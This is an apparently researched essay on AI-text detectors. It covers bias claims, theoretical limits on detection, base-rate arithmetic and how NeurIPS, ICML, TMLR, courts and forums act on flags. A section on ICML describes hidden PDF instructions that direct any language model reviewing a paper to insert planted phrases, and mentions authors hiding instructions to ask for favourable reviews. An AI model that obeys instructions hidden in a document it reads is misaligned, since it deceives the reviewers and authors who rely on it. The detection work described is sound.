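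Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, argues that current detectors aren't racially biased and that the 2023 finding is out of date. He wrongly says GPTZero did not exist at the time, when it was one of the seven detectors Liang's team tested, but he is right that the technology has changed a great deal. He also ran Pangram on two stories Kundizeza had written in 2018 and 2021, and it labelled both fully human. These results suggest that Pangram doesn't generally mistake Kundizeza's style for AI writing, but they don't show how Kundizeza wrote the 2026 story. The prize had drafts and interviews bearing on that question, which Chakrabarty did not have.

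If Kundizeza wrote the story unaided, as the prize concluded, Pangram made a serious error. But one error wouldn't establish that the detector is biased, that is, makes more errors about one group of writers than another. Measuring bias requires many texts of known origin from both groups, and the check of the Pan African Review covers only one group.

Among the unedited abstracts from 2023–25 that Karr and colleagues studied, Pangram flagged 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues note that scores rise with the share of long and academic words, and they warn of higher rates in the humanities. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, where a rate of 26.6% would have produced about 20 flags. Theologians probably used long words then too, so it is more likely that many of the recent abstracts had passed through a language model.

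A detector that is equally accurate on every group's unaided writing can still flag some groups more often, because those groups have more reason to use a model. Someone who writes a letter in Portuguese and has a model translate it, or who asks a model to correct every paragraph, produces text with a model's wording. Saha and colleagues found that detectors wrongly labelled some translated reviews as fully machine-written, at about the same rate as polished reviews. Where the rules allow such help, most of these false accusations will be against people working in a second language.

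### A limit on every detector, and a reply

All of these failures involve particular detectors, and a better one might avoid some of them. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that no detector can exceed:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

An AUROC of 1 means that machine texts always score higher than human ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. TV, or total variation distance, measures how much machine and human text differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and the probability that a person's does. If the set with the largest difference contains 70% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 when people and machines produce each text with the same probability, and 1 when they never produce the same text.

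The limit on AUROC follows from a limit at each threshold, where the share of machine texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags a share x of human texts can therefore catch at most x + TV of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against x. The curve lies inside a square of area 1, and the limit at each threshold excludes a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV. AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula rearranged.

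| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 20% |

The last column comes from setting x to zero. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 can miss one machine text in ten if it must never flag human text as machine-written. Sadasivan and colleagues expected language models to get better at imitating people, which would reduce TV and bring every detector closer to random guessing.

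Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the formula in their reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), but pointed out that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Two sources that are hard to tell apart from one sentence may be easy to tell apart from a hundred, because small differences accumulate. Unless people and machines write exactly alike, enough independent samples will bring TV arbitrarily close to 1.

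Suppose that some feature appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones, and that the two kinds of sentence are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) for a single sentence is then 0.2. In texts of 25 independent sentences, 84.6% of machine texts and 15.4% of human ones have the feature in at least 13 sentences, so TV rises to 0.69.

| Sentences | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
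|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Sentences in a real text aren't independent, since a writer who favours a construction will repeat it. Detection therefore requires longer texts than this example suggests, and a short post may never contain enough evidence.

For text that a model wrote entirely, the newest data support Chakraborty and colleagues. TV is at least the share of machine texts a detector catches minus the share of human texts it flags. Pangram caught 97% of the reviews that models generated from the paper alone and flagged no human reviews, so TV for such reviews is about 0.97 or more. In Epoch AI's test in June 2026, Pangram made no errors on passages of about 500 words, even though the machine passages came from recent models. The higher error rates for texts under 100 words also fit the argument about length.

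Models have become far more capable since 2023 without becoming much harder to distinguish from people. This is consistent with the formula, which only describes what would happen if TV fell. One likely reason TV hasn't fallen much is that developers train models to give answers people prefer rather than to write as a typical person would. A model trained to imitate human prose closely might be harder to distinguish. A low detection rate from one detector doesn't prove that human and machine writing are alike. Pangram recognised only 32% of the machine-written proofs that Huang and colleagues gave it, but another detector might recognise more.

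Editing leaves measurable traces too. The AUROC of 0.98 for edited abstracts from 2013–15 implies a TV of at least 0.8 between those abstracts and their originals. Pangram labelled a quarter of the more lightly polished reviews "AI" or "Mixed" and none of the human ones, which establishes only that TV is at least about 0.25 for those reviews. A longer polished text should be easier to recognise as polished, but its length doesn't help determine who supplied the argument. If a model expands an executive's notes into a 5,000-word reply, the reply contains more machine wording than a short one would, but no more evidence of what was in the notes.

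## What can an editor, employer or court conclude from a flag?

An editor who receives a flagged letter has to decide what to do about one person based on one result. The chance that the flag is right depends on what the rule allows, as well as on the detector's error rates and the base rate.

### The same flags under different rules

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 letters and models generated 200 of them. A detector that finds 98% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 800 will raise 196 correct flags and, on average, 0.8 wrong ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be right.

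Now suppose that the journal lets people polish letters with a model but not generate them, and that 50 of the 1,000 letters were generated and the other 950 polished. In tests on peer reviews by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled 98.3% of the generated reviews and 3.1% of the polished ones "AI". At those rates it would flag 49 of the generated letters and 29 of the polished ones, so only about 63% of its flags would be right. An employer who dismissed everyone flagged in a similar set of memos would dismiss 29 people for using a tool they were allowed to use.

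Both results come from the same formula. If b is the base rate of rule-breaking texts, t the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of permitted texts that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

With the polishing figures, b would have to be about 76% for 99% of the flags to be right. The example is unfavorable to the detector because it assumes that every honest writer used a model. If half of the 950 honest writers had not used one, Pangram would wrongly flag about 15 letters, and 77% of its flags would be right.

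The detector flags the same letters whatever the rule, but the rule determines which flags are right. The table applies three rules to the second pile, with rounded figures. The figures in the last row are for a case where half of the writers who polished their letters declare it and nobody who generated a letter does.

| Rule | Flagged violations | Flagged but allowed | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
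| Polishing allowed | 49 | 29 | 1 |
| No use of models | 79 | 0 | 921 |
| Any use allowed if declared | 64 | 15 | 461 |

Under a full ban, every flag is correct, but the detector misses 92% of violations. Counting Pangram's "Mixed" label as a flag would catch about 290 of the 1,000 letters. Under the disclosure rule, the editor can discard the 15 flags on permitted letters by checking the declarations.

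### Bans, polishing rules and disclosure

At *PRiMER*, Morley and colleagues treated detectors' scores as evidence that a letter's authors had falsely attested that they hadn't used generative AI to create its content. But a writer who had used AI only to polish a letter might sign the same statement honestly, believing that polishing isn't creating content, and still get a high score. A ban that mentioned polishing would remove the doubt.

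Peer reviewers commonly face rules that let them use a language model only to polish their writing. ICLR 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis and ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language-processing conferences, allow models for grammar and paraphrasing but not for content. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce such a rule. In its guidelines, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) expects reviewers to read the paper and form their own opinion before they have a model refine the language, but no detector measures whether they have formed one.

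For its 2026 conference, ICLR also required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it produced. It said it would reject without review any paper with extensive undisclosed use. The disclosure rule is worded generally, so it seems to cover authors' replies to reviewers as well as their papers.

Disclosing AI use can hurt honest writers. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) cites sixteen experiments in which more than 27,000 readers rated creative writing lower when it carried an AI label. It also cites a study that found colleagues judge workers who disclose AI use to be less able and less driven. Writers who expect this have a reason not to disclose, so a disclosure rule that nobody checks will mostly penalise the people who obey it.

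### Rejections at NeurIPS

The best-documented use of a detector to punish authors was at NeurIPS 2026, in the track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track's rule required humans to have substantially written each paper, with AI "used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and ask for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

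The organisers divided each paper into windows of about 100 words, and a paper's score was the percentage of windows that Pangram flagged.

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track or another rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
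| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof |

The small windows were a safeguard, because Pangram's default windows were 250 to 350 words long here, and it might flag a whole window when only part of it was machine-written. Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of the papers with default windows, but in 2.2% with small ones. Small windows also made generated papers harder to catch. When the organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with default windows, but only seven reached 90% with small ones.

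As a control, they ran the detector with its default windows on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, and all scored below 50%. They also had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly edit passages from ten of those papers, and Pangram flagged none. The second test is too small to be reassuring, because a detector that wrongly flags 3.1% of polished passages would flag none of ten passages 73% of the time.

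The rejections are still fairly safe, for two reasons. Saha and colleagues think polishing alone is unlikely to get most of a paper's windows flagged, unless the author's style repeatedly causes the same error. The rule also concerned who wrote the text, which is close to what a detector measures. If NeurIPS had required only that the ideas be human, the same scores would have been much weaker evidence.

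Authors could appeal decisions on the 123 borderline papers by submitting a document with a version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final one, and show that the AI had added no new substance. This is the right evidence to require, but the requirement favours authors who happen to use software that saves every version. Authors had no ordinary right of appeal for the 77 papers rejected on the score alone, although their drafts might have been just as informative.

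### Hidden instructions at ICML

ICML 2026 banned language models for some reviewers and allowed others limited help. It enforced the ban without a detector. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the PDF, they hid from human readers an instruction for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer is very unlikely to have used both phrases by accident. People then read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

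The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, because 398 of these reviewers were reviewing in return for having their own submissions considered. The rejections also affected their co-authors. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference keeps the names of people it finds to have broken its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals on request.

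Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of at least one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001. For comparison, Saha and colleagues calculate that a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 75 false accusations in 75,000 human-written reviews. ICML could calculate its error rate without knowing how people write because it had drawn the phrases itself.

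A reviewer can easily escape the trap by deleting the phrases, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and the people caught were mainly those who pasted in a model's answer without reading it closely. The phrases also don't show how much of a review the model wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

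Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, advises authors against hiding instructions in their papers to catch reviewers who use language models. Some conferences may reject any paper that contains hidden instructions, whatever their purpose, because other authors have used them to ask for good reviews.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, tried talking to authors instead. He chose ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR says that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that authors turned up for seven of the papers. For one paper they answered everything, for three they could explain the general idea but not the technical details,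 and for three they failed basic questions, such as where the paper supported a result claimed in its abstract.

The author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah found the error while reading the paper, and the author admitted it. TMLR rejected that paper as well but invited a corrected version. An author can evidently understand a paper and still get it wrong, although understanding it let this author recognise the mistake.

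Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, both of which Pangram rated 100% AI. An editor who wants to know whether someone understands an argument should therefore ask in a live conversation, since a model can write an emailed answer.

The sample was small, and Shah had picked papers that already looked bad, so the results are weak evidence about authors in general. The work took 20 to 25 hours. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that the journal will automate it for a subset of submissions from January 2027. Some authors will have to complete an interview with a program called greCAPTCHA before their papers go to reviewers.

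Shah and three colleagues developed the program, which writes questions about a paper and grades the answers. It asks, for example, why the authors made a design choice that the paper doesn't explain, or under what conditions the method would fail. In a test, 31 researchers each answered questions about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. The program's scores separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.90, but its lowest error rate was about 20%, so perhaps one genuine author in five would fail. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

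That error rate is several times Pangram's 3.1% on polished reviews, but the interview tests something closer to what an editor wants to know. Participants complained about rigid grading, and one said the program had marked them wrong about something they had designed themselves. Others worried that the test would favour fast typists and fluent English speakers, and that co-authors can't answer questions about parts of a paper they didn't work on.

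### Rules that need no detector

Some editors act on defects that anyone can confirm. The preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would ban all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contained conclusive evidence that they hadn't checked a model's output, such as fabricated citations or leftover chatbot remarks. Reiter, an editor at the language-processing journal *TACL*, supports rejecting any paper with fabricated citations. *TACL* also rejects papers that a language model wrote, but he calls it bad practice to do so solely on a detector's flag. Editors check such cases by hand, and a second editor reviews the decision. One sign he looks for is paragraphs that don't connect, even though each sentence is fine individually.

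Conferences have also begun to limit how many papers an author can submit. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one that has no author qualified to review. These limits apply equally to human and machine writing. In 2026, papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors made up about 20% of submissions, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with authors on the programme committee. ICLR acknowledges that some of these papers were excellent, and that newcomers may now offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did none of the work.

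A medical journal could similarly limit each person's letters per year. If other journals had done the same, that would have stopped the physician who published more than 80 letters on 58 topics, without anyone having to decide who wrote them.

### Europe's duty to disclose

The marking duty in the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide the models. Under Article 50, organisations that use the models must also disclose that a text is machine-generated or machine-altered if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This disclosure duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also doesn't cover individuals who use a model for non-professional purposes.

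Many corporate rebuttals would probably qualify for the exception, since a press officer normally reads a statement before the company releases it. A machine-drafted letter that a journal edits and prints would probably qualify too. Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Deloitte's staff in Australia reviewed the models' output but missed some of the false references. A firm that did the same in Europe might still be exempt from the duty.

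A flag therefore can't show that a company broke this rule. The company's records of who checked the text, and when, would be much better evidence.

### Prosecutors and defence lawyers

US prosecutors in the Northern District of Texas ran several defence filings in a criminal case through the AI detector Pangram and gave the court the results, according to Koebler (2026) in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*. They wrote that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT". The defendant, Khalwinder Bhengura, had been found guilty in October 2026 on two of three charges connected with registering and voting as a non-citizen.

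The flags gave the court little new information. The district requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some of the filings included a statement that a tool had helped prepare parts of them. Pangram's results were mixed. The prosecutors argued that the defence team had drafted almost nothing of substance, because most of the unflagged text was quoted from evidence and case law. That is a fair inference about who wrote the sentences, but it doesn't show who chose the arguments.

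They also told the court they were trying to limit their effort on motions they considered meritless. Judge Mark Pittman criticised the defence for arguments that were "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless" and clearly machine-generated. If the arguments had no merit, the judge would have had to reject them even if a lawyer had written every word.

Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) reports the response of Mario Herrera, one of the defence lawyers. He said he had prepared for the trial in four days while the lead attorney was in hospital, and had reviewed and edited everything the AI helped to write. He pointed out that Pangram can't determine whether the law in a document is correct, and that the prosecutors had not identified any false citations. The point about citations matters more, because invented cases are the problem courts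 have most often found when lawyers relied on a chatbot.

Prosecutors can make the same mistakes. On the day of Koebler's report, the Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

Courts also have a technical reason for caution. Legal documents repeat standard wording and use a narrow vocabulary, which leaves a detector less evidence for telling AI drafting from human drafting. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. After recalibrating their detectors using filings that judges had already criticised for fictitious citations, the researchers found signs of AI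 drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026. A judge can conclude very little from a score that a lawyer submits without the detector's settings and a test on legal text.

Pangram's co-founder, Max Spero, told Koebler that law firms have begun using the detector internally to check whether junior lawyers and paralegals draft briefs with AI. An employer can check a flag more easily than a court or a journal can, because it can usually look at earlier drafts on its own computers and ask the employee to explain the argument the same day.

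### Two professors and a forum

People also post detector scores in public, where they don't have to say which rule they are enforcing. In August 2026 the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann published an essay against tariffs in the *Financial Times*. He had used AI to shorten it, which broke a newspaper rule he said he had not known about. A political scientist posted screenshots in which Pangram scored the essay above 70%, and the post had about 146,000 views by the end of the month. The newspaper added a note to the essay and began a review.

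That same month Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, argued in the *San Francisco Standard* that the University of California should bring back the SAT admissions test, partly because applicants now use AI to write their essays. She had used AI to edit her article, which the *Standard* allows. A student newspaper ran the article through Pangram and printed the score of 33%. Saunders, who describes both cases, says Stankova spent the rest of the week defending herself while nobody discussed her argument about admissions.

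Her critics could fairly call her inconsistent, but her use of an editing tool has no bearing on whether the SAT predicts how students will do at Berkeley. That depends on test scores and grades. The two Pangram scores show how much of each text the detector attributed to a model, so they can't be compared as degrees of guilt. One essay was a violation and the other acceptable only because the newspapers had different rules.

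The forum LessWrong screens new users' submissions with Pangram, and some users have insisted that they used no AI. Ruby searched old posts for false flags, partly to be fair to these users and partly to try to win a bounty that Spero had publicised. Besides the passages from before 2020, Ruby checked 631 from 2020 to 2022, and Pangram flagged none of those either.

Ruby also sampled 80 posts a year by new users and 80 by established ones. In 2026 Pangram flagged 74% of the new users' posts and 6% of the established users', up from 16% and 3% in 2024. With so many flags and such a low false positive rate on old human text, a flagged new user who denies using a model is probably wrong or lying. However, the old posts included no human writing polished by a model. Some of these users may have written every argument themselves, had a model fix the English, and then forgotten this or not thought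 it worth mentioning.

### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

Many readers think undisclosed machine drafting cheats them. Cantrill (2026) argues in *The revolt of the reader* that writing forces people to test their ideas, and that readers notice and care when someone has skipped it. He cites a survey in which 78% of 668 software developers said they stop reading immediately when they detect a language model's writing. Spero asks in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* why he should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write. Whitcomb would happily call a machine's work a masterpiece if it were one, but considers it fraud when people present that work as their own.

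The survey's respondents chose to take part and reported their own habits. Readers who rarely use chatbots also recognise machine text little better than chance, so some of these developers may be giving up on text that a person wrote. But the complaint about effort doesn't depend on the survey. NeurIPS likewise says that authors who submit machine-generated text in papers leave reviewers to do the checking.

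Saunders defends the other position, that only the argument matters. He has a stake in the question because he writes with a model's help, which he discloses. He quotes the political scientist Alexander Kustov's observation that a detector estimates the probability that a text is AI-generated, not that it is bad. He also cites a small experiment in which people scored the same human-written article lower after hearing that AI was involved. If a label can lower the score, readers who check a detector first may judge the argument less fairly.

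Whether using a language model was deceptive depends on what the writer led readers to believe. Few readers think a chief executive personally wrote a company's statement about faulty meters, so a machine draft deceives them no more than a press officer's would. But a writer who uses AI and signs a statement denying it is deceiving people. Personal essays fall in between, because people disagree about what a byline implies.

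Authorship can also matter to whether a claim is true when the claim rests on the writer's word. If a letter says "in my clinic, patients stopped taking this drug because of headaches", the evidence is that a doctor saw it happen. ChatGPT turned Shigeki Matsubara's anecdote about a former editor-in-chief into the letter-writer's own experience, so a reader has reason to ask whether a model altered such a sentence. Readers don't need to know who wrote a letter to check its claim that a paper's table adds up to 112 patients and its text to 121, because they can do the addition themselves.

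A flag may still be a sensible guide to what to read first. *Organization Science* rejected a larger share of submissions with high scores, and *An analysis of AI generated content*, which scored workshop papers by the NeurIPS method, found that the best ones were still mostly human-written. An editor with 200 unsolicited letters and an hour to spare can reasonably use such averages to decide where to start. But averages don't show whether a particular objection is correct, so a scientist or company whose claim is under attack can't rely on them. For instance, Pangram's flag on David Sacks's post has no bearing on whether he is right that two companies leading the field could slow down by themselves.

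### The order of checks

The evidence supports checking the text first and using a detector last. An editor, or anyone else who receives a suspect reply, should first find the sentence it disputes in the original and see whether the reply addresses it. This check takes minutes and exposes the most common failures, such as a criticism that repeats a limitation the authors had already stated. It works equally well on human writing. If the reply doesn't address the disputed sentence, the editor can decline it without mentioning AI.

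The editor should next check that each cited work exists and that it supports the claim it is cited for, since the letter about ivermectin cited real papers for things they didn't show. The editor can ask the writer for supporting quotations, as Seth Leopold's journal does, which leaves the work to the person who made the claim. The editor can also show a false citation to the writer, a co-author or a court, and any of them can confirm that it is false.

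If the reply is relevant and its sources check out, most editors can send it to the people it criticises. They need to investigate further only if a rule about AI may have been broken, or if the argument rests on the writer's own experience or expertise. In those cases, the best next step is a short live conversation, in which the writer should be able to explain why the objection matters and what evidence would answer it. The editor should allow for nerves, weak English and parts that a co-author wrote, because greCAPTCHA often failed genuine authors.

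Drafts can show which ideas were in the text before the model revised it, which a conversation can't. A version history with notes, a rough draft and then a model's revision is good evidence that the model polished the writer's own work. It isn't conclusive, because someone can slowly retype a model's text into a document. Missing drafts aren't conclusive either, because many honest people write a 400-word letter in one sitting and keep nothing. Asking for drafts is fairer when the journal has told writers in advance to save them.

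A detector is worth consulting only after that, and its result needs to come with the detector's version, the threshold, whether "Mixed" counts as a flag, and whether someone submitted the whole text or one chosen passage. If the rule allows polishing with a model, a flag alone leaves a substantial chance that the writer followed the rule. If the rule bans models completely, a flag is much stronger evidence of a violation, and the editor may decide to reject the letter because of it. The criticised paper's authors would still need to know about any error the letter had found.
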